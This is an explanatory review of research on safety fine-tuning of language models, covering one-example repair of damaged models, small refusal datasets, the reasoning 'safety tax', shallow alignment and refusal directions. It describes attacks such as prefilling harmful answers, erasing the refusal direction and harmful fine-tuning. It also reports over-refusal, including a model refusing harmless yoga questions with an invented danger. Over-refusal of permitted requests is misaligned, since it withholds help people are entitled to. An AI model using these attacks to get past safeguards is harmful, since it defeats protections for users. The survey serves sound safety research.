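| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

In the safe example, a user asks "How can I bypass system security checks?", and the assistant apologises, declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. Training on this example worked just as well after the model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples. It also reversed the milder damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Training Llama to write database queries had raised the success rate of attacks on it to 18.5%, and the safe example reduced this to 0% without lowering the model's score on the queries.

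Each model ended up slightly below its own original rate. Mistral, the least safe to begin with, was still the least safe after the repair. This suggests that the harmful training had covered up each model's earlier behaviour and the example uncovered it. If the example had instead taught the models something new about harm, there would be no particular reason for the results to follow the old ranking.

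Zhang and colleagues chose this example from 256 candidates, most of them based on Anthropic's red-teaming prompts. They looked for the one that, when used for training, best brought the model's replies to harmful prompts close to those of the original, undamaged model while keeping its replies to ordinary tasks close to those of the model being repaired. The search therefore relies on both the original safe model and a supply of harmful prompts.

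Zhang and colleagues compared how well different single safety examples repaired a damaged Llama 2 chat model. Every example removed most of the damage, but some worked better than others. Each of three general refusals, such as one to "How can I cause damage?", lowered attack success from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%. Examples from a specific category lowered it to between 0.6%, for counterfeiting money, and 16.4%, for malware.

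One successful example, which the selection method picked from 10,000 samples of Anthropic's preference data, barely counts as a refusal. The user asks to hear "something bad", and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. After training on this exchange, the damaged Llama 2 and Llama 3 models had attack success rates of 0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal's meaning matters, rather than its wording. This example hardly supports that conclusion, because the reply expresses no objection to harm. Apparently, training on almost any reply that avoids answering is enough to stop these two models from complying with harmful requests.

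The wording of the one training example does affect how the repaired model refuses. The original Llama declined a request about pipe bombs by explaining the danger and the legal consequences. The repaired model apologised, declined in a single sentence and added "Please follow safety guidelines", nearly the same ending as in the training example. So the example restored the decision to refuse but also changed the phrasing, as we would expect from the style account.

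Zhang and colleagues checked that the repaired models could still do mathematics, summarise conversations and answer general knowledge questions. Those tasks contain few alarming words, so a model could do well on them and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. When the researchers applied a stronger version of the correction directly to the weights, the model started refusing harmless requests. The single example may therefore cause more over-refusal than the reported scores reflect.

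### Why one example can do so much

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair through the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that a training example calls for in each of the model's weights. For one weight matrix, the gradient g is a matrix of the same shape. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes it as a sum of simple patterns:

g = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each product uᵢvᵢᵀ is one pattern of change, and the singular value σᵢ is its strength. The patterns are in order from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient that the first k of them account for is

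CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²)

where r is the total number of patterns. If a gradient had three patterns with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the first alone would account for 9/11, or 82%. For a safety example in Llama 3.1 8B, the first 20 patterns account for 92% of the gradient, out of thousands that a matrix of that size could hold. The figures for the other three models are between 86% and 95%. The example therefore asks for a change of a fairly simple kind.

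The next step is to see whether other safety examples ask for the same change. Let U contain the directions uᵢ from one example's gradient, and Ū those from the average gradient of the whole safety set. Their overlap is

φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(rank U, rank Ū)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the rank is the number of directions. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions have nothing in common and 1 if one set lies entirely within the other. With a single direction on each side, 30 degrees apart, it would be cos² 30°, or 0.75. For the best general refusal, Zhang and colleagues measured overlaps from 0.85 in Llama 2 to 0.94 in Qwen. One example therefore pushes the weights in much the same directions as the full set.

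These measurements alone don't show that safety examples are unusual. The gradient of a short text can have only about as many patterns as the text has tokens, so a harmless example of the same length would also have a simple gradient. A single Llama model wrote all the refusals in the main candidate set, so they probably share many of their opening words. The loss is usually largest on those words, so the overlap could come more from similarly worded apologies than from a shared response to harm.

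Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence through a direct intervention. They restored the damaged models' earlier safety by changing their weights using only the strongest 20 patterns. They also found that damaged Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps depends on how many directions matter, not on model size. The proof assumes that few directions matter, so it explains the fast recovery only if that assumption holds.

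These results come from models that developers had already trained to refuse. In the base model that Pham and colleagues used, 50 safety examples lowered attack success only from about 58% to 50.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those 50 were mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained only on the refusal. A clean test would be to train a base model on that single example alone.

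### Ten examples for a reasoning model

Training a model to reason at length often makes it less safe. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with the reasoning model s1.1-7B, which gave safe replies to 38.3% of harmful prompts on average across three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it appears to be built on, gave safe replies to 82.8%, so much of the safety the researchers wanted was probably there before the reasoning training.

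Xie and colleagues compared three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal, from *Safety Tax* (2025), puts the same short chain of thought before every refusal, so the model learns to decline without reasoning. STAR-1's chain of thought applies a written safety policy to the request. R1-ACT trains the model to restate the request and judge whether it is harmful before continuing. The researchers trained s1.1-7B on each full dataset and on just ten examples from each.

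| Training data | Examples | Safe replies, average of three tests | Harmful replies on BeaverTails prompts | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% |
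| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 43.8% |

Ten examples were enough for most of the gain in safety. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the training activates knowledge the model already has. Ten requests can't cover the range of harms in these tests, so the researchers are surely right that the model didn't learn about those harms from the data.

But the ten-example models also refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless questions, which the original model had always answered. The model trained on ten STAR-1 examples was the safest of the three and also refused the most harmless questions. The models had learned something closer to a general habit of refusing than to using their own judgement. This isn't surprising if the share of refusals in the training data matters, because there were no ordinary examples to balance the ten.

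More examples alone didn't stop the models from refusing harmless questions. With 1,000 examples, the DirectRefusal and STAR-1 models still refused about half of them, often by repeating stock phrases from the training data. Only the model trained on the full R1-ACT set did clearly better. That set includes about 100 harmless requests with helpful answers, while the ten-example sample had only harmful requests. The full set is also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless examples, but they are the more likely cause of the improvement.

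R1-ACT's results on BeaverTails prompts also show that whether a few examples seem to be enough can depend a good deal on the safety test. The model trained on 959 examples gave safe replies 98.4% of the time on three tests, but harmful replies 40% of the time on a fourth, which used a different judge.

*R1-ACT* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that reasoning models recognise harmful requests but still comply with them. Kim and colleagues showed four models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and asked whether each prompt was harmful. Reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs judged this about as well as ordinary chat models. The researchers then added an instruction to decide whether a request was harmful before responding. Without any training, this lowered the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model carried out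 from 80.2% to 54.6%.

Even when instructed to judge each request, the model answered more than half of the harmful ones, so a reminder is only part of what it needs. Training on the full R1-ACT data works better, possibly because it also teaches the model to stop once it has judged a request harmful. In each harmful example, a fixed sentence follows the judgement and states that the request needs no further consideration.

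Some reasoning models are unsafe without having lost earlier safety training. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and compares them with the "safety-trained Instruct versions" of the same source models. That wording implies that DeepSeek started from versions without safety training. After training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 45.4% to 93.3%, above the 80.7% of its Instruct counterpart. About a thousand examples can evidently do more than restore a chat model's old refusals, although the distilled models may have learned some caution from R1's replies.

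These examples also give only limited safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a distilled 7-billion-parameter model after training on STAR-1. It reports that all the model's replies were safe when the harmful request appeared directly in a long text, but 45% were unsafe when the model had to piece the request together from fragments.

### The safety tax

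Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. Xie and colleagues measured it on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% before safety training, 40.7% after training on STAR-1, 21.1% after R1-ACT and 18.5% after DirectRefusal. Accuracy also fell as the amount of data grew, from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the DirectRefusal set from 100 to 300 to 600 examples. For reasoning models, then, extra safety examples can keep lowering accuracy even after the gain in safety has levelled off.

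Xie and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from training a model on text that another model or a person wrote. Their remedy is to show s1.1-7B each chain of thought and each reply in the safety data and ask it to express them in its own words. They discard rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of doing it, and keep the original text in those cases. These are the average scores for reasoning and safety:

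| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting seems to work because a model already gives fairly high probability to words it would choose itself, so the rewritten examples have a lower training loss and require smaller changes to the weights. Both versions have the same prompts, and their replies have the same gist, so neither the topics nor the decision to refuse can explain most of the damage. Rewriting may also have restored some variety to DirectRefusal, whose fixed chain of thought teaches the model not to reason at all.

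*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety data. As López-Ávila and colleagues describe it, the method puts an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, keeps the replies that a safety classifier accepts, and trains the model on them. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on datasets written by stronger models. In the same experiments, DirectRefusal lowered a small Qwen3 model's reasoning score from 44.95% to 40.62% and made it refuse 83.6% of XSTest's harmless questions.

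The loss in reasoning ability varies a lot between studies. Wang and colleagues report that STAR-1 lowered reasoning scores by only 1.1% on average, and from 60.4% to 57.4% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Xie and colleagues saw a fall of 17 percentage points with the same data. They started from a different model and used partly different tests, but their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also five times as high. Some of the loss may therefore come from training too hard on a small dataset, and a developer could avoid that part without rewriting the data.

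Saving computing time is a weak reason to prefer short replies. *Safety Tax* compared training a 32-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal, which has short replies, and on SafeChain, which has long chains of thought from a stronger model. On eight processors, training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and about 15 minutes, or 47% longer, with SafeChain.

### How researchers choose small datasets

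Many small safety datasets are filtered from much larger ones. Wang and colleagues began STAR-1 with 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, each with its own policy, and DeepSeek-R1 used the relevant policy to write a chain of thought and a reply to each prompt. GPT-4o then scored every example for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three.

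The dataset was reduced to 1,000 examples by repeatedly removing the one with the highest discard score. When an example's source and category both have at least an average share of the data, its score is the product of those two shares. For instance, an example from a source with 30% of the data and a category with 25% would score 0.075. The final set contains roughly one in 530 of the original prompts, drawn from BeaverTails and other collections that took a lot of human work.

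Other researchers let the model's own weaknesses guide the choice. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier estimates from a reasoning model's hidden states how likely it is to refuse at each point in its reasoning. The selection score is

MS = I − I′

where I is the highest estimate during the reasoning and I′ the estimate just before the answer. A model that seems 90% likely to refuse while thinking but only 20% likely at the end scores 0.7 on that prompt. Yin and colleagues trained on the 700 highest-scoring examples from a pool of 40,000 taken from WildJailbreak.

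The researchers call the results of training on 700 selected examples comparable to training on the whole pool of 40,000. On WildJailbreak's test prompts, attack success in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 38% to 6% with the 700 examples and to 1% with all 40,000, so the small set clearly gives most of the benefit. It also kept slightly more of the model's ability. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, the model scored 45.4% before training, 44.7% after training on the small set and 42.9% after training on the full set. However, the main comparison is with two larger filtered sets and has no random sample of 700, so it can't show how much the selection contributed. Since ten examples were enough for most of the gain in Xie and colleagues' experiment, 700 random ones might have done nearly as well.

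Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, compared training on hard prompts with training on randomly chosen ones. They took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each one 64 times, and used three classifiers to judge every reply. They kept the 2,388 prompts that the model answered harmfully in some attempts but not all, so that each came with a safe reply in the model's own words. They then trained one version of the model on the half that most often drew harmful replies and another on a random half.

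| Training data | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half, plus as many harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Random half, plus as many harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% |

Choosing the hardest prompts lowered attack success by one to three percentage points. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts, by 19 points in the mixed version, so the model may simply have become more cautious. Adding harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks changed the results far more than choosing the hardest harmful ones. Both kinds of prompt came from WildJailbreak, and the 5,000 harmful ones required 320,000 replies, although the researchers say their method needs no curated dataset of clean examples.

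Pham and colleagues found that refusals spread over categories had an advantage of seven percentage points over random examples at 150 examples, but about one point at 500.

A dataset with many human-devised categories may also be less varied than its labels suggest. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026), jailbreak families with quite different wording produced overlapping patterns inside the model. The model needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks when the examples were selected to cover the main directions in its hidden states than when they were selected for varied text.

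Choosing examples well is a form of curation, and the number of final examples doesn't reflect most of that work. Machines now do nearly all of it, often cheaply. Pham and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the replies to about 3,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails as refusals, for roughly $0.70 in fees. Collecting the prompts had taken much more effort.

How much a developer needs such collections depends on the starting model. The prompt "How can I cause damage?" and a one-line refusal, which anyone could write in a minute, were enough to repair a damaged Llama 2 chat model. A base model needed several hundred safety examples in the experiments with 20,000 ordinary examples, and nobody has repeated those experiments with prompts written that casually. Developers also need good harmless examples to keep a model from refusing harmless requests, and none of the methods for choosing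 harmful examples provides them.

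## What safety fine-tuning changes inside the model

Training on one refusal was enough to repair a damaged chat model, and the gradient from that example corresponded to a fairly simple change to the weights. Researchers have studied what such changes do by comparing models before and after safety training and by altering hidden states while a model was running. The results fit the refusal-tendency account best. Chat models seem to represent harm and refusal separately, so training could strengthen the link between the two without teaching anything new about harm. But most of these measurements come from finished chat models, so it is hard to tell where their representation of harm came from.

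### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. Then they went through each answer token by token and measured how far the two versions disagreed about what should come next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position k of the answer is

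D_k = Σ_w p_chat(w | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) · log [p_chat(w | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) / p_base(w | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1})]

The sum runs over every token w that could come next. The divergence is 0 if the two versions make the same predictions and gets larger the more their predictions differ.

Suppose only two words are possible at each position, with invented probabilities. At the start of the reply, the chat model gives "I" (as in "I cannot") a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.8), or about 1.34. Ten words into a harmful answer, the chat model might give the two possible words 0.55 and 0.45, and the base model 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then only about 0.005.

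In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. A chat model that has begun a harmful answer therefore continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

They also found that a refusal opening is enough to make a base model look safe. On its own, the Llama base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model's training data contains plenty of text in which someone begins to decline and then keeps declining, so the model continues the same way.

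This supports the style account, but only for the wording of a refusal. Every reply in the experiment was given the opening, and a base model that has to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" would presumably refuse harmless requests too, such as one for a pancake recipe. A chat model also has to choose which requests get the opening. The KL divergence can't show what that choice depends on, because the change in the output would be equally shallow whether the model read the request carefully or just reacted to the word "kill".

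Qi and colleagues think ordinary training data encourage shallow alignment. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, if a model nearly always opens with a refusal, training rarely penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

The weakness appears when someone else writes the start of the answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and given 40 tokens, in 57.0%. The style account predicts this, but a model that recognises the harm could also behave this way if it had no practice in stopping.

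*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* isolates the part of alignment that comes from adjusting only the final choice of each token. It reports that this part is large, particularly for safety, but that tasks requiring reasoning and an understanding of context depend on something deeper.

### Training a model to stop midway

The probability of a whole harmful answer h is a product:

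p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If safety training reduces the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the answer is very unlikely. But given h₁, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.9.

Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second factor as well. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight after the request, as usual. The other half, it learned to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k anywhere from 1 to 100. The loss for one example is

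L = −log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)

where r is the refusal. The resulting text is odd, because the assistant begins to list materials and then breaks off to say that it can't fulfil the request. The researchers trained the Llama 2 chat model on these examples, together with ordinary instructions and its own earlier answers to them.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Attack success before | Attack success after |
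|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised text added to AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in the harmful answers. The model lost little general quality. A judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 51.8% of the time before this training and 49.5% after. Further training on harmful data could still undo its safety.

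These 256 examples taught the model that it can refuse at any point in a reply, which standard harmful-prompt datasets leave out, however many kinds of harm they cover. The examples can hardly have taught it what is harmful, because the original chat model already refused nearly all such requests when users asked plainly.

A second experiment tested whether the model's safety depends so heavily on the opening tokens of its response. Training the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised attack success from 1.5% to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept its predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. The penalty also helped when the training data was harmless. Training the model to summarise conversations raised attack success to 23.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it, and the penalty made the summaries only slightly worse.

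### The refusal direction

Something inside the model must determine which opening it chooses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states just after the instruction, where the model is about to reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

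r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Two harmful instructions produce (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average (4, 3). Two harmless ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 2), which average (1, 2). The refusal direction is then (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). If a question about the benefits of yoga produces (1, 1), close to the harmless average, adding the refusal direction moves it to (4, 2), close to the harmful average.

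Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the experiment was much the same. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers removed the direction from the hidden states, the models stopped refusing many harmful requests.

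Changing the hidden states changed the behaviour, which is evidence that the two are causally linked and not just correlated. The result is also consistent with the repair of damaged models using one example, because pushing the states along a single direction is a simple change. The yoga reply, which invented a danger, is another case in which a model's stated reason reveals little about why it refused.

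The name "refusal direction" is partly an assumption. Arditi and colleagues calculated the direction as the difference between the models' average activations on harmful requests, which the models refused, and on harmless ones, which they answered. The two groups differ in both harm and refusal, so the direction could represent either one or a mixture. Adding the direction makes the model treat yoga as dangerous if the direction represents harm, or decline first and then produce a reason if it represents refusal.

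### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. They examined the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, which ends with formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn.

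At the end of the instruction, the model's internal states grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the end of the full prompt, the states grouped requests by how the model would respond, so a harmful request it would answer was grouped with the harmless ones. For some jailbreaks, the state at the end of the instruction still indicated harm, but the refusal signal at the end of the prompt was weak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these jailbreaks suppress the refusal without changing the model's representation of the request as harmful.

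This fits the refusal-tendency account, because training could then make a model safer by strengthening the step from the first signal to the second. The harm direction also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. A general readiness to refuse could therefore spread across topics more easily than knowledge of a particular harm.

To check that the two directions do different things, the researchers added a question to each instruction, roughly "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, it normally answered "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

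The first result is strong because a push that merely made the model more negative would have favoured "No". The switch to "Certainly" therefore suggests that the model now represented the instruction as harmful. The second result is weaker, because "No" is also a natural word for refusing. The refusal direction may have kept the answer at "No" by promoting negative words, regardless of whether the model represented the instruction as harmful. A reader raised a similar problem in a discussion of the researchers' online summary, asking whether saying "No" counts as refusing at all. The researchers replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional name for the direction, which may have only the shallow effect of producing refusal words.

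A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It still worked after the researchers trained a model to accept harmful instructions. A model can therefore lose its refusals but keep much of the harm signal, which helps explain why refusals are so easy to restore.

If jailbreaks work by breaking the link between the harm and refusal signals, training could try to strengthen that link. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the two directions in both the prompt and the reply, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. Like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, this method extends the effect of safety training beyond the opening words of the reply.

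### More than one kind of refusal

Later studies found that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions, each of which can control refusal. These directions form a cone, a region that widens from a point, and the difference between two averages gives only one of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, and those for safety and content rules were closer to one another than to the rest. But steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. The model answered fewer harmful requests and wrongly refused more harmless ones.

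*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares safety refusals with "I don't know" refusals in more detail. It uses 213 sets of four prompts, with topic and phrasing nearly constant within each set. In an invented example, one prompt asks for the phone number of a made-up company, which the model can't know, and another asks for a real person's private number, which it shouldn't give. The other two ask for numbers it can properly provide. Subtracting the model's activations on each answerable prompt from those on its refused partner gives one direction for ignorance and one for safety.

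The researchers measured the cosine of the angle between the safety and ignorance directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the layer where the two were most similar, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested, or an angle of roughly 37 to 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the two kinds of refusal have a lot in common. The directions separated clearly only in the last layers, where the safety direction was associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and the ignorance direction with words such as "presently". Son and colleagues infer that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

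This shared component may explain why training on refusals of harmless medical questions made vision-language models safer. If refusals given for different reasons have much in common inside the model, training on one kind should strengthen the others. The shared component also means that whether a trained model refuses depends less on the rationale, at least when the rationale comes after the refusal.

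The sharing wasn't symmetrical, however. Son and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected ignorance refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on ignorance refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the part the two share. Another possibility is that an unfamiliar name is an easy cue for ignorance, and a classifier that relies on it learns nothing useful about safety.

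Son and colleagues took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about how the model is about to respond. The results therefore show that refusals over harm and refusals over ignorance partly share a decision to refuse, but they provide little evidence on whether the model recognises harm and ignorance in the same way earlier. Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that all six models handled correctly, which leaves out the borderline cases where the two kinds of refusal might differ most.

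### Safety training in an artificial language

Unlike these studies, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) tracked a model as it learned to refuse. The model was a small network trained on an artificial language. The researchers treated an instruction as a task applied to an object. For example, "design" is harmless with "cycle" but harmful with "bomb", while asking for the history of bombs is fine. In the artificial language, the tasks are operations on strings of symbols generated by a set of grammar rules. The researchers labelled certain combinations of task and string unsafe. The network first learned the language and the tasks, then learned to produce an empty output for unsafe combinations and the normal output for the rest.

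In one study, supervised fine-tuning and two other safety training methods all made the network's hidden states for safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters, and stronger training moved the clusters further apart. The change in the weights was small and acted mainly on unsafe inputs, pushing them towards a layer's null space, the set of inputs that the layer maps to zero.

In an invented example, a layer turns an input (a, b) into 2a. A safe input (2, 0) gives 4, and an unsafe input (1, 2) gives 2. After safety training, the layer computes 2a − b. The safe input still gives 4, but the unsafe one gives 0, so the next layers receive nothing from it. If a jailbreak shifts the unsafe input to (2, 0.5), the result is 3.5, and the network treats it almost like the safe input. Jain and colleagues saw this with their artificial jailbreaks, and their presentation of the work shows that stronger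 attacks produced hidden states closer to those of safe inputs.

Strings in the artificial language have no meaning outside the experiment, so the network had not already learned a concept of harm. It learned which combinations to refuse from the safety data. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a new boundary between safe and unsafe, as the knowledge account says. This doesn't show that fine-tuning a real language model mostly works that way, because pretraining has already exposed the model to a huge amount of writing about bombs and crime.

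Jain and colleagues confirmed some of the findings on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions with a similar structure. The chat versions separated the two groups more clearly than the base versions did. But in the artificial language, the correct output for every unsafe input was empty, and chat models refuse most unsafe requests. The clusters could therefore reflect the model's upcoming refusal as well as its detection of harm, an ambiguity that Zhao and colleagues later tried to resolve.

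The jailbreak results also seem to disagree. Jain and colleagues argue that a jailbreak succeeds because the model processes the request as if it were safe, while Zhao and colleagues argue that the model may still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it. Both could be right about different attacks, or even about the same attack at different points in the network.

### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

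In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) extend the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* to safety. They argue that safety training teaches a model already capable of carrying out harmful requests to choose the correct "reasoning direction", which means either fulfilling or refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. They describe this as an implicit two-way classification, so they expect a small part of the network to be enough for it.

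The hypothesis is similar but not identical to the refusal-tendency account. It assumes that the model has the knowledge and reasoning ability to carry out a harmful request. Knowing how to pick a lock is different from knowing when it would be wrong to explain how, and learning to classify requests correctly could include learning some of that second kind of knowledge.

To test the hypothesis, Li and Kim compared hidden states for a harmful request on its own, the same request followed by "Sorry, I can't", and the request followed by "Here's how". In safety-trained models, the state for the request alone was closer to the state with the refusal. In models without safety training, it was closer to the state with the compliant reply. The difference appeared in both early and late layers. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a model trained to answer such requests with "Sorry, I can't"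 would probably give the same result under any of the three accounts.

Their second test removed parts of the network to see which abilities declined. They sorted its units, mainly neurons and input channels, into those that matter for safety, for general usefulness, for both, or for neither. Only 1.3% to 1.4% of the units mattered for safety alone. When they froze these and the most important of the shared units, 7.5% of the total, the model kept much more of its safety during later training on other tasks. They also safety-trained LLaMA 7B by changing only the roughly 20% of units that had seemed to matter for neither, and report that the model lost no general ability.

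The freezing experiment is good evidence that the units Li and Kim identified are important, and it has practical value. It is weaker evidence that safety depends on so few units, because a small group could be necessary for refusal while the recognition of harm depends on much of the network. Li and Kim's category of shared units allows for this.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes a related idea, that safety occupies its own set of directions in the weights or hidden states. It found that the weight directions with the strongest effect on safety also affected usefulness, and that harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. It concludes that safety is "deeply entangled with general learning". This doesn't directly refute Li and Kim, who looked at individual units, but it casts doubt on there being a cleanly separate safety module. It is harder to reconcile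 with the separate harm and refusal directions, but the findings could both hold, because a direction can distinguish two groups on average even if they occupy mostly the same space.

Qi and colleagues' results also limit the hypothesis. A model that had firmly settled on refusing would not continue a harmful answer just because someone had supplied the answer's first words. Li and Kim accept that their hypothesis covers direct requests but not jailbreaks. They argue that safety training should teach a model to reconsider its choice at every step of a reply, and that alignment might then no longer need to be called "superficial". In a later paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they blame the problem on training that relies on models learning the safety judgement implicitly.

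### How the training method shapes refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested whether refusal relies on the same few parts of a network regardless of training method, by training three base models in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the second, each reply began with a chain of reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, preference training, taught the model to favour a good reply over a bad one. The first two used 16,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails.

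| Base model | Attack success on StrongREJECT with added jailbreaks: supervised / with reasoning / preference | Harmless XSTest prompts refused: supervised / with reasoning / preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% / 6.7% / 1.2% | 59.6% / 42.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% / 7.9% / 0.0% | 36.0% / 0.8% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4% / 4.3% / 3.8% | 62.4% / 24.0% / 32.0% |

The refusal directions also differed between methods. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning and training with reasoning used the same prompts, so the difference between their directions must come from the replies. This agrees with the finding that models trained on rationales tend to use more of a prompt's meaning than models trained on a fixed apology. Preference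 training used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so its results mix the effects of method and data.

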